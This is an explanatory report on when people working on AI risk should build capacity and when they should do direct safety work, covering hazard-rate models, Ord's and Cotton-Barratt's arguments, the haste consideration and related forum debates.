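# When to build capacity and when to work directly on AI risk

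## The choice between building capacity and direct work

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation drastically. Many researchers and philanthropists fear that it could go very badly, even causing human extinction, and a small field has formed to lower that risk. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working on the problem full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

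People who work on AI risk, or fund that work, have to decide what kind of effort to contribute and when. Direct work itself lowers the risk, for example through an experiment that shows how to catch an AI system deceiving its operators, or a campaign that gets a government to adopt a safeguard. Capacity building increases the people, money, skill, trust or institutions available for direct work later. Course setting means finding out which direction the whole effort should take and turning it that way. The philosopher Toby Ord used the term "course setting" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. He gave the example of a movement that trains specialists against one danger when it should be training generalists. The sooner somebody notices the mistake, the less training is wasted.

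Capacity building and direct work overlap. A good safety paper may solve part of a technical problem and also persuade a few students that the problem is worth a career. Ord allowed for this, and thought early research was worth doing mainly when it had side effects like these.

### A researcher and a funder

Suppose that in 2026 a machine-learning researcher has three years free, and a funder has ten million dollars for AI safety. The researcher can run safety experiments, or teach and recruit other researchers. The funder can pay researchers' salaries now, pay for a training programme, or put the money in the stock market and give away a larger sum in 2029.

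In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares doing a little direct work yourself with using the same time to bring an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend nearly doubles your own lifetime contribution. Bergal calls this the naive case, because it fails if such friends are hard to persuade or if the direct work you gave up was unusually good. Most of her evidence is about persuasion. She admits she has no rigorous method for comparing capacity building with direct work, but based on her own and her colleagues' intuitions, she thinks many people whom research and policy organisations now hire would do more good by founding or shaping a capacity-building organisation. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, which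 is a reason to take her view seriously but also a possible source of bias.

The funder faces an older question in philanthropy, whether to give now or to invest and give later. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate*, pointed out that most people accept that a government should borrow to spend earlier on social programmes. The usual answer varies between governments, foundations, individual donors and people choosing careers, and he suggested that real differences between them might explain why. One such difference between the researcher and the funder above is how fast their resources can grow. Money in the stock market grows by a few per cent a year. A young field whose new members recruit others can grow much faster for a while, although Ord expected the growth to level off once the most easily reached people had joined.

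### What the answer depends on

The choice between building capacity and direct work depends heavily on when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasts differ by decades, so a useful model must represent that uncertainty. The hazard rate is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The survival probability is the chance that it has still not arrived after a given number of years. If the hazard rate is constant at h, the survival probability after T years is e^(−hT). This probability falls to one half after 0.693/h years, which is the median time to arrival. For example, a median of five years implies a constant hazard rate of 13.9% per year and a 66% chance that transformative AI has not arrived after three years.

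These rates compound continuously, so 20% growth multiplies a quantity by 1.22 over a year, and a hazard of 13.9% means a 13% chance of arrival within the year. Continuous rates differ little from annual ones here and make the algebra much simpler.

Effort on a problem also has diminishing returns, meaning each unit achieves less than the one before. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) assumes that, for a problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. On that assumption, going from ten researchers to twenty helps as much as going from a thousand to two thousand, and one extra researcher matters a hundred times more in a field of ten than in a field of a thousand.

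Depreciation is the yearly rate at which past research, influence or skill loses its usefulness. A safety method designed for one generation of AI systems may not fit the next, and a friendly contact at one laboratory is of little use once a rival takes the lead. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that research depreciates by 3% a year and influence over AI developers by 25% a year, so half of any influence is gone after 2.8 years. Cook, who chose the numbers, said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five.

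A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model counts later results for less. Impatience is one reason to discount, but Cook and Corlouer set their rate at 2% because another catastrophe might strike first and make all the work on AI pointless. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts for 21% of a success in 2022. A patient funder gives later benefits nearly the same weight as present ones, and funders who differ in patience can end up spending in different periods. In the simplest cases that Trammell (2021) analysed in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient spend nothing later.

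### A small model

The following model, created for this report and not taken from a published source, compares doing direct work now with building capacity first. Someone has one unit of effort, which may be money or working time. They can use it for direct work today, or build capacity for T years and then use everything they have for direct work. Capacity grows at rate g. Direct work loses relevance at rate d for each year between when it is done and when transformative AI arrives.

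Take the case where everyone knows that arrival lies exactly A years away. A unit of work done today will have aged A years by then, so its value at arrival is e^(−dA). If she builds for T years instead, she has e^(gT) units. She does the work at year T and it ages only A − T years, so its value at arrival is e^(gT) × e^(−d(A−T)). Divide this by the value of working today and A drops out:

multiplier from waiting = e^(gT) × e^(dT) = e^((g+d)T)

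Growth and depreciation both favour delay, because later effort is larger and the work has lost less of its value by the time it matters. With growth g at 20% a year and a delay T of three years, Cook and Corlouer's 3% depreciation rate for research gives a multiplier of 1.99, and their 25% rate for influence gives 3.86. The multiplier keeps rising until T reaches A, so under this model somebody who knew the date would only build capacity until the last moment and then put all of it into direct work. That is too simple even with a known date, because some research steps must be done in sequence. Ord thought it obvious that nobody should hoard research labour until the last possible year.

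Now suppose that nobody knows the date and that arrival has a constant hazard h. A unit of work done today will age for an unknown number of years. Averaging its remaining relevance over all possible arrival dates gives h/(h+d), a fixed number that we can call c. If she waits T years, there is a probability e^(−hT) that transformative AI has not yet arrived. In the remaining cases it has come while her effort was still unspent, and that effort is worth nothing. Where it has not come, she has e^(gT) units to use. Because the hazard is constant, the wait that lies ahead of her at year T has exactly the same odds as the wait that lay ahead at the start, so each unit of work again has an expected relevance of c. The expected value of waiting is e^(gT) × e^(−hT) × c, and dividing by the value of working today, which is c, leaves:

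multiplier from waiting = e^((g−h)T)

Depreciation does not affect the choice under a constant hazard. If the date is known, later work is done closer to when it is needed, so it has less time to go stale. Under a constant hazard, the expected wait is always the same, so a paper written in 2029 has as long to go stale as one written in 2026. A discount rate, by contrast, makes no difference when the date is known, because all results arrive at the same time, but under a constant hazard it has to be subtracted along with h.

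The table applies the second formula to three years of waiting. The 20% column might describe a young field that is recruiting fast, and the 5% column might describe money in the stock market.

| Median arrival | Hazard rate h | Chance that AI has not arrived after 3 years | Multiplier if g = 20% | Multiplier if g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years off | 2.8% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| 5 years off | 13.9% | 66% | 1.20 | 0.77 |
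| 2 years off | 34.7% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In every case in the 20% column, capacity grows by a factor of 1.82 in three years, so the cases differ only in survival probability. If the median date of the event is 25 years away, the survival probability reduces this gain only slightly, and building first is worth 68% more than working at once. If the median is two years away, the event happens before the new recruits finish training about two times in three.

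The length of the wait changes the size of the multiplier but never moves it from one side of 1 to the other. That depends only on whether g exceeds h. At 20% growth the break-even median is about three and a half years away, and at 5% it is about fourteen. So a researcher and a funder who agree completely about when AI will arrive, say in five years' time, can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake: she should build up the field, and he should not leave his money in the stock market. (He could of course pay for her training programme, which gives his money her growth rate.)

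Capacity building can be the better choice even under a very short forecast if its growth rate is high enough. Someone who can turn one unit of effort into two within a year has a g of 69% for that year, so her break-even median is one year. The same issue came up in the LessWrong comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, where a reader asked whether short forecasts should push people towards direct work. The reply was that this was true of programmes aimed at secondary-school pupils, but that in many other cases, including some university students, newcomers were doing useful work in less than a year. If that is typical, capacity building is still the better choice under most short forecasts, but if only the quickest recruits manage it, the 20% column is closer to the truth.

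### The build-for-ever problem

The formula has a serious defect. Whenever g exceeds h, the multiplier keeps rising with T, so thirty years of building is better than three, and three hundred is better than thirty. Because the hazard is constant, the researcher faces the same odds in 2029 as she did in 2026, with a larger team, so she again chooses to build. A constant hazard also means that transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, and when it does, she will have achieved nothing, because building looked best at every date and she never started direct work.

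The model gives absurd results for long delays. If the median arrival date for transformative AI is 25 years away, the model gives a one in sixteen chance that it will not have arrived after a century. Capacity growing at a continuously compounded 20% a year would by then be about 485 million times its starting size, so in the model, waiting a century to start direct work is worth about thirty million times as much as starting today. At that growth rate, a field of a thousand people would exceed the present world population within eighty years.

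A puzzle of this kind by John Pollock from 1983, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), asks when you should drink a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who may spend one day in Hell in return for two later days in Heaven, and God offers him the same bargain again each evening. Each acceptance is sensible when he makes it, but if he always accepts, he spends eternity in Hell. The paper argues that the ability to bind oneself in advance can save a rational person from such losses. The funder could do this by writing a spending date into the deeds of a trust. That would ensure he eventually spends the money, but it would not tell him which date to choose, because in the small model every date is worse than some later one.

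*The philanthropist's paradox*, a 2017 forum post about a trust fund that grows for ever and never pays out, gives an obvious reason for the gains from waiting to run out. At some stage the fund will be large enough to solve all the world's problems, and further growth then has no point. The post adds that this reasoning fails if the cost of solving the problems rises faster than the fund does.

If capacity grows by a fixed amount each year instead of compounding, there is a definite best time to switch to direct work. Suppose capacity increases each year by a fifth of its starting size. After T years it is 1 + gT, and the expected value of waiting is proportional to (1 + gT) × e^(−hT), which peaks at T = 1/h − 1/g. If the median deadline is two years away, T is negative, so the best plan is to start direct work at once. If it is five years away, the best plan is to build for a little over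 two years, but she gains only about 6% over starting today, so the decision hardly matters. If it is 25 years away, the best plan is to build for 31 years. She then accepts a better-than-even chance of being too late, in return for a team seven times as large if she is not. *An optimal stopping paradox* describes a similar case, in which a company's value rises linearly while its chance of surviving decays exponentially. If selling pays whatever the company is then worth, the expected price peaks and then falls, so the owner would not wait forever, as the post concludes, unless the company's value compounded.

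Cook and Corlouer built a second model in which a stock of skills, people and trust grows until its owners convert it into direct work. In all their results, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely date for AI to arrive. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it might be a reductio against the model. The result follows from the model's assumptions. If work matters only around the time when people do it, its value in a given year is capacity multiplied by the chance that AI arrives that year. Just after the most likely date, that chance is falling slowly while capacity is still growing quickly, so the product keeps rising. For anyone who finds the result unacceptable, the assumed growth rate, which starts at 40% a year and falls to 20%, is worth questioning.

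Diminishing returns also reduce the gains from waiting, by an amount that depends on their form. For research, Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress. In the small model, the 1.82-fold capacity after three years then yields only 1.20 times the results. The multipliers for a field growing at 20% fall from 1.68, 1.20 and 0.64 to 1.10, 0.79 and 0.42 respectively, so under this assumption the researcher who expects AI in about five years should start direct work at once. This form of diminishing returns lowers the hazard threshold to 6%, but below it the multiplier still rises forever, because the results of compounding effort still compound, only more slowly. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption removes this problem. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, exponential growth in effort adds only a fixed amount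 each year, and a constant hazard eventually outweighs linear growth.

When the first million dollars of research in a year buys more than the tenth, it makes little sense to save all the direct work for the end. In the small model, the choice is between working now and waiting, but a field with several hundred people and several funders can do some of each, and usually has to decide how much of each to do.

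### The main positions

Ord argued in 2014 that people should spend the early years on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and leave most work on specific risks until the dangers are closer. Cotton-Barratt replied a year later that some direct work should prepare for the earliest dates AI might arrive, because only people working now can help if it comes soon. Advocates of patient philanthropy want funders to invest for far longer, and 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* introduces their case by noting that $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about $125,000 in a century. Cook and Corlouer concluded from their main model that funders concerned with AI should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on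 AI safety?* also implies faster spending when AI is near, but its optimal rate never exceeds 5% a year.

Bergal thinks capacity building is still underrated in 2026. A more recent argument is that funders should save money to buy research from AI systems once those systems can do it well. Some people plan for AI to arrive late, even though they think early arrival is more likely, because they expect their work to do more good if it arrives late, while others do the reverse. Some would put resources into delaying AI, which in the small model means lowering h.

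## The case for building capacity and setting direction first

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* is about all dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with AI as the main example. Ord expected the work of reducing these dangers to take decades, so he asked which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more later. He found one reason to work late, which he called nearsightedness, and four reasons to work early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

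### One reason to wait and four to start

Nearsightedness means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will be useful. Ord imagined a woman who thinks AI is the largest risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another danger was more serious, or that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than anything technical. Ord's complaint was that she had left herself open to bad luck she could have avoided by doing the work later, not that she had failed to foresee this.

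Nearsightedness, like depreciation in the small model, favours delay when the date is known but not when the hazard is constant. Waiting helps people see the danger more clearly only if the danger is getting closer or they are learning about it for some other reason.

Course setting is worth more when done early, as in the example above of a movement training the wrong people. Ord counted writing his own essay as course setting.

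Ord used "self-improvement" to mean any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A university degree is one example, and it is most useful early in a career, when more years remain to use it. Better time management, political influence and gains to an organisation also count. He thought it particularly important to lower the risk that an organisation or movement collapses.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A fundraising campaign can grow faster, but only until it has used up the easy opportunities. Ord thought that an extra hour spent on building a movement in its early days could well produce a hundred extra hours later. Over thirty years, that is growth of about 17% a year, which is less outlandish than it sounds but leaves no room for the levelling off that Ord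 expected. He suggested treating it as self-improvement, rather than growth, when an organisation learns to raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 and then stays at that level. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another, however many people are working. Builders cannot put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. If safety research is like this, a large team that starts late cannot make up the lost time. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, and the examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

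Serial depth is the only one of these effects that favours doing the research itself early. The others favour building things that will still be useful if the plan changes. Ten years of papers on self-improving AI are of little help against a pandemic, but money, political influence and committed supporters can be used wherever they turn out to be needed. Ord called these general-purpose resources, and thought their flexibility made them especially resistant to nearsightedness.

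### Ord's guesses and his schedule

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He seems to have been measuring both against an hour of later research. If so, an hour of movement building in 2014 could have been worth a hundred hours of specific research that year. He had no data for either figure and said quantitative models might show big gains he had missed.

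The guess of a tenth rested on four possibilities: the research might address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others would do anyway, or be much easier with later tools. If these are independent and equally serious, each has to remove about 44% of the value to leave a tenth. If only one applied, it would have to be close to certain. In a later forum discussion, Ord considered one such possibility, that AI systems may eventually do a hundred times as much work on a topic as people can do now. A 50% chance of that only halves the value of working on the topic today. The chance would have to be 90% to cut the value to a tenth, and he thinks it is hard to be that confident about most topics. By the same reasoning, his 2014 figure looks like the pessimistic end of a range.

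Ord suggested that the best career advice might change over the coming decades, from movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. He wanted more effort on growth, self-improvement and direction "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. Someone who accepts the essay's whole argument could therefore conclude that it is now time for direct work, at least if there is less time left than he expected.

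The careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly argued in *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* that expertise and smoothly running organisations take decades to build, so a thirty-year-old could reasonably spend their time now preparing for dangers that will be most severe in twenty or thirty years.

Ord did allow for some early research because of its effect on direction, ability or growth. It could help set the course by showing whether a risk was credible and which parts of it mattered. It could also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and it would help with fundraising and recruitment, since a movement that stays abstract for too long has trouble surviving.

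### Objections from readers

A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gave several more reasons to start direct work early. The first was that a movement needs something to form around. People who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract others who only talk. The reader soon acknowledged that this is close to Ord's exception for recruitment, but it goes further. If research is the best form of recruitment, a field cannot put off research until it has finished recruiting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related point that direct work aimed at AI arriving early builds a research community that can move to other problems if AI arrives late.

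The reader also argued that research teaches things that planning cannot, just as philosophy students learn things from Plato and Hobbes that they would not learn from summaries. Ord could accept this too, by counting such research as course setting. He and the reader differed on how much direct work a movement needs in order to learn. The reader thought people should try several things, publish what they find and continue with whatever looks promising. This limits the damage from nearsightedness, because people who change projects every year spend less time on a wrong one.

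The remaining worry was that groups dissolve and people lose interest, so people should use their energy while they have it. In the small model, a yearly chance of collapse has the same effect as the hazard rate. If a movement grows by 20% a year and has a 5% yearly chance of falling apart, building it is worth no more than building a stable movement that grows by 15%. Ord's answer was to treat preventing collapse as urgent early work. But if the group collapses anyway, its published research survives, while its recruiting network probably doesn't.

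Another reader asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time. In a growing field, people who work on AI safety early do a larger share of the total work. Somebody replied that this advantage cancels out, because the first people solve the easy problems and leave only harder ones. That is correct if everyone who follows gets to contribute. But if AI arrives after ten years, the people who would have started in year twenty never do, and the early work makes up a much larger share of the work that counted. Cotton-Barratt made this argument with explicit models, and Ord added a postscript to the essay calling it "a major additional reason" for early direct work. The postscript contradicts his earlier claim that early research is valuable only for its effects on direction, ability and growth.

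### The haste consideration

Two years before Ord's essay, Wage (2012) argued in *The haste consideration* that recruiting should come first. He thought most people, if they were strategic about it, could persuade somebody at least as effective as themselves to take up altruistic work within two years. He then compared two lives. In one, you do nothing useful for two years and then work as hard as you can until you retire. In the other, you spend the two years recruiting your equal, who would otherwise have done nothing, and then you stop. By assumption, the second life does at least as much good as the first, so the two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as all the working years that follow in the first.

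Wage concluded that people should give special attention to what a career would involve in the next few years, and he counted years of study as a major drawback. Ord also valued early recruitment but thought early study was a good investment. They differ because Ord assumes you will take the degree at some point and asks when, while Wage compares the time spent studying with the same time spent recruiting.

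A deadline changes Wage's calculation. Suppose AI will arrive in A years and the recruit can start work at once. If you work alone, you contribute A years of work. If you spend two years recruiting and then both of you work, you contribute 2(A − 2) years. Recruiting therefore produces more work when A is more than four. With 30 years left, recruiting produces 56 years of work and working alone produces 30. With five years left, the totals are six and five. If the recruit also needs a year of training, the break-even point moves to five years.

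*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a forum post written nine years after Wage's, claimed that nobody in the effective altruism movement seemed to believe the argument any more. The post reports that the movement grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 and by about 10% a year in 2018–2020. Once a movement has reached everyone likely to join, the only effect of earlier recruiting is that it got there sooner. Individual recruiters also run out of people to persuade, because close friends are much easier to win over than friends of friends. The post suggests that some students should spend about a month of full-time work on recruiting, and others a year.

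In the small model, building capacity beats immediate work whenever capacity doubles in less time than the median wait for AI. Wage's two-year doubling time is short enough on most forecasts. At 10% annual growth, a movement takes about seven years to double, which is too slow for anyone whose median is five years. The AI safety field seems to have grown faster. According to the post, the field's growth was tapering too, but its number of full-time workers grew by around 40% a year between 2017 and 2025. Bergal's naive case for recruiting a friend is essentially the same as Wage's argument.

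The post also gave a reason to doubt that recruits are as flexible as Ord assumed, because many members did not follow when the movement's leaders changed their priorities. A commenter replied with an example in which a year of recruiting in 2015 produces two years of other people's work. By 2020 the recruiter has found a cause ten times better than the old one, but only a quarter of the recruits have moved to it. They supply half a year of work on the better cause, which is worth five years on the old one, so recruiting has still done five times as much good as a year of direct work in 2015. The post's author conceded much of this but still thought recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty, partly because recruiters become more fixed in their opinions and have less time to think.

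On the same numbers, somebody who had saved enough in 2015 to pay for one year of work in 2020 could have spent all of it on the better cause, for a value of ten. Recruiting would have produced six and a half, including one and a half from the recruits who stayed with the original cause. Donors who change their minds can redirect all of their money but only some of their recruits, so if the change is large enough, saving does more good even though money grows more slowly.

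In January 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum reposted Ord's essay and asked whether the movement should have put more into community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One commenter agreed, saying that the movement lacked the talent and power needed for big problems and had repeatedly taken good people away from activities that were helping it grow. Another agreed, mainly because she thought people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the discussion. These are only two opinions, and neither commenter estimated what the extra growth would have achieved.

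### If AI is only a few years away

Ord took his dates from a survey whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the sample. In 2014, those dates were about 25 to 35 years away. The survey's published version, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives a 90% chance by 2075.

According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees probably expect it sooner than most researchers do. A more serious problem for Ord's argument is that the median respondent also gave a 10% chance of its arrival by 2022, only eight years after his essay. On his schedule, the movement would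 still have been recruiting and looking for the right direction then.

*Broad Timelines* put Ord's median at 2038 in March 2026. That date has hardly moved, but it is now twelve years away instead of 26. The first two rows of the table show how shorter intervals affect his argument, by spreading his 2014 guesses evenly over thirty years and applying the same yearly rates to five years and three. The last two rows show how much later work would have to improve to make up for the time spent on course setting or study. All the figures assume a known arrival date.

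| | 30 years off | 5 years off | 3 years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of specific research now, relative to the same research just before arrival | 10% | 68% | 79% |
| Hours of later work gained from one hour of recruiting now | 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Improvement needed to repay a year in which everyone does only course setting | 3% | 25% | 50% |
| Improvement needed to repay a four-year degree | 15% | 400% | cannot repay it |

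The argument from nearsightedness is much weaker with five years to go. Research done now keeps about two thirds of its value, and the systems that researchers need to make safe probably resemble the ones they can already study.

With five years left, only short forms of self-improvement are worth the time. A four-year degree would have to make someone five times as productive in the remaining year to make up for the time spent studying, but a six-month course would need to make them only about 11% more productive.

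Setting direction is still worthwhile if a few people do it while the others work. Stopping a whole field for a year to reconsider its strategy made sense with thirty years ahead, when a 3% improvement was enough to make up for the lost year, but it makes much less sense with five.

Growth depends on the kind of resource. At 3% a year, money grows by about 16% in five years, a small gain compared with the risk of missing the deadline. By Ord's figures, recruiting still roughly doubles the hours of work. The true gain could be larger, because those figures spread growth evenly, while movements tend to grow fastest at the start. Either way, the recruits have to become useful quickly.

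Serial depth is the only effect that gets stronger as AI gets closer. Ord's vagueness about it mattered little in 2014, since a lead time of a couple of years was small compared with three decades. An April 2023 forum summary of the essay and of Ord's later Twitter thread on the subject lists the other four effects but omits serial depth. If AI is four years away, work on a safety method that needs three year-long rounds of experiments, each building on the last, has to begin within a year, whatever the field is doing to grow.

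## The case for early direct work aimed at the soonest dates

Ord's argument for growth and course setting assumed that AI would arrive in 25 to 35 years. In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt asked what changes when nobody knows the date. If AI arrives in fifty years, a couple of generations of researchers will have had a chance to make it safe, but if it arrives in ten, only the people already working on the problem and the few who join them quickly will have. The total effort will then be smaller, and with diminishing returns each extra unit is worth more. He concluded that, other things being equal, people should do direct work earlier than Ord's argument suggests and aim more of it at the dangers that might come first.

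Suppose AI will arrive in either 10 years or 50, and that people will do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work by the first date and 10,000 by the second. If the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total, an extra year is worth ten times as much if AI comes early. A researcher who thinks the late date is five times as likely should still aim her work at the early one, because that does twice as much good in expectation. She should switch only if the late date is more than ten times as likely.

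Cotton-Barratt thought an early arrival of powerful AI would call for different work as well as more of it. Encouraging people into safety careers makes sense with decades to spare, but with less time he favoured working directly on the technical problem, for example by looking for ways to give an AI system the values its designers intend. Researchers might also have to guess what the first powerful systems will look like and solve the problem only for those. He suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival, since one strategy was unlikely to serve both well.

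A reader of the forum post *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which announced Cotton-Barratt's report, asked what work aimed at early dates would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, finding ways to contain a dangerous system, and collecting good data on human values in case values are easy for AI systems to learn. He accepted that all of this could turn out to be useless. The reader also wondered whether such work was hard to identify because nobody knew how to do it. If so, the argument for this work would fail, no matter how neglected the early dates were.

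### Problems of unknown difficulty

The example above assumed that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work. Cotton-Barratt gave his reasons for this in an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, about problems that somebody has to solve only once, such as a research question. He imagined that each problem has a difficulty D, so that any effort short of D achieves nothing and effort of D solves the problem completely. People can estimate D fairly well for a task like giving every child a laptop. For fusion power, or for writing down a precise description of human values, they may not know it to within a factor of ten. As a rough test for that degree of ignorance, he proposed that you should never be more than 30% sure that D lies between some number and ten times that number.

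Suppose you think that making AI safe will take somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and you find each tenfold step within that range equally likely. There are four steps, so each carries a 25% chance. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes ten times as much work. If D lies between a and b, the chance of success by the time people have done x units of work is:

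chance of success = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Differentiating this gives the extra chance from one more unit:

marginal chance = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000 and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000. The limits a and b affect only the constant, and not by much. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and another's spans three, their constants differ by a factor of two. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt left the limits out of his simpler models and treated the marginal value of work as proportional to 1/x.

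The formula holds only between a and b. If AI arrives before people have done the minimum amount of work, one more researcher-year adds nothing. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that a problem may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a large routine part. Someone who thinks safe AI needs both a clever idea and years of routine testing should expect little from a small effort aimed at a very early date.

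A field that tackles many separate problems can also have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt imagined a field with about as many problems of difficulty 1 to 10 as of difficulty 10 to 100, and so on, where hard problems are no more useful on average than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each group brings about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

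Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although it is unclear how much of that comes from companies having found the easy drugs first. Cotton-Barratt also cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones, where extra work loses its value more slowly. That paper counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress, but AI safety was a young field in 2015.

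### Two models of soon and later

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. In the soon problem, S, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI by 2035. In the later problem, L, this happens between 2035 and 2085. He ignored dates after that because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them.

His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. An extra unit of work on a problem is then worth the probability p of facing that problem, times the relevance n of work done now, divided by the total resources r that the problem will receive before the deadline. Relevance allows for nearsightedness: if n is one half, an hour of work today is worth half an hour done just before AI arrives. Dividing the value of soon work by the value of later work gives:

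v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In the second model, work breeds more work. The total effort on each problem grows exponentially from what people have done so far, which Cotton-Barratt called h. If someone increases that total by 1% today, it will still be 1% larger when AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is a thousand researcher-years or a million. The growth rate and the arrival date therefore drop out, and what matters is how large a percentage one extra unit represents today:

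v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt then asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 5, without discussion | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 5, without discussion | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
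| Past work, later to soon | 5, without discussion | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on the soon one.

Cotton-Barratt chose two models that err in opposite directions. The first leaves out the colleagues and funders that good research attracts. They matter more for work aimed at later dates, because they have decades to attract others in turn, so the model is too favourable to work aimed at early dates. The second assumes that growth continues until AI arrives, however long that takes, which is too favourable to work aimed at later dates. He thought the truth probably lay between them. Neither model includes funders who leave because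 the best opportunities have gone, a possibility he raised in a separate essay.

The assumption of endless growth makes a large difference. Suppose work on the later problem grows by 20% a year but levels off ten years before AI arrives. An extra 1% of work today then makes the field reach the same final size slightly sooner, so it adds only about a third of 1% to the total work done by the time AI arrives. If growth in soon work never has time to level off, the second model's result triples from 0.66 to about 2, and soon work comes out ahead in both models.

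### How firm the estimates are

Five or eight people from one institute is a small sample, and the eight who estimated the probabilities had discussed them first, which may have brought their answers closer together. The estimates still differ enormously. With the lowest estimate of every ratio, the first model gives 0.12, which favours later work by a factor of eight. With the highest estimates, it gives 153.

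If the probability ratio stays at its median, 19 of the 25 possible pairings of a relevance estimate with a resource estimate favour soon work in the first model. In the second model, only two of the five estimates of past work do so. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could change the conclusion from clearly favouring soon work to clearly favouring later work. He thought the estimates deserved more effort, partly because so few people had given them any attention.

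He also warned that the logarithmic assumption mattered a great deal. If returns follow a square root instead, as Wagner-Döbler found for young fields, the value of an extra unit falls in proportion to 1/√x. The tenfold difference in total resources then counts for a factor of only 3.2, and the first model gives 1.04, nearly a tie. In the second model, a 1% increase is now worth more to a larger field, so the tenfold difference counts against soon work and the result drops from 0.66 to 0.21. One paper that counted contributors is weak evidence for the square root, but it is enough to cast doubt on the factor of three.

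Cotton-Barratt's weaker conclusion holds up best. It is that neither soon work nor later work is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity for one kind of work will often beat a typical opportunity for the other.

### The probability needed to favour soon work

The models also determine how likely early arrival must be for soon work to be the better choice. In the first model, the median estimates of relevance and resources multiply to 15, so soon work is better whenever the probability ratio is above 1/15. In the second, the threshold is 1/3. The table also gives each ratio as the chance that AI arrives in the first 20 years, given that it arrives within 70.

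| Probability ratio, soon to later | Chance of arrival in the first 20 years | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 6% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.22 (the 2015 median) | 18% | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 3 |

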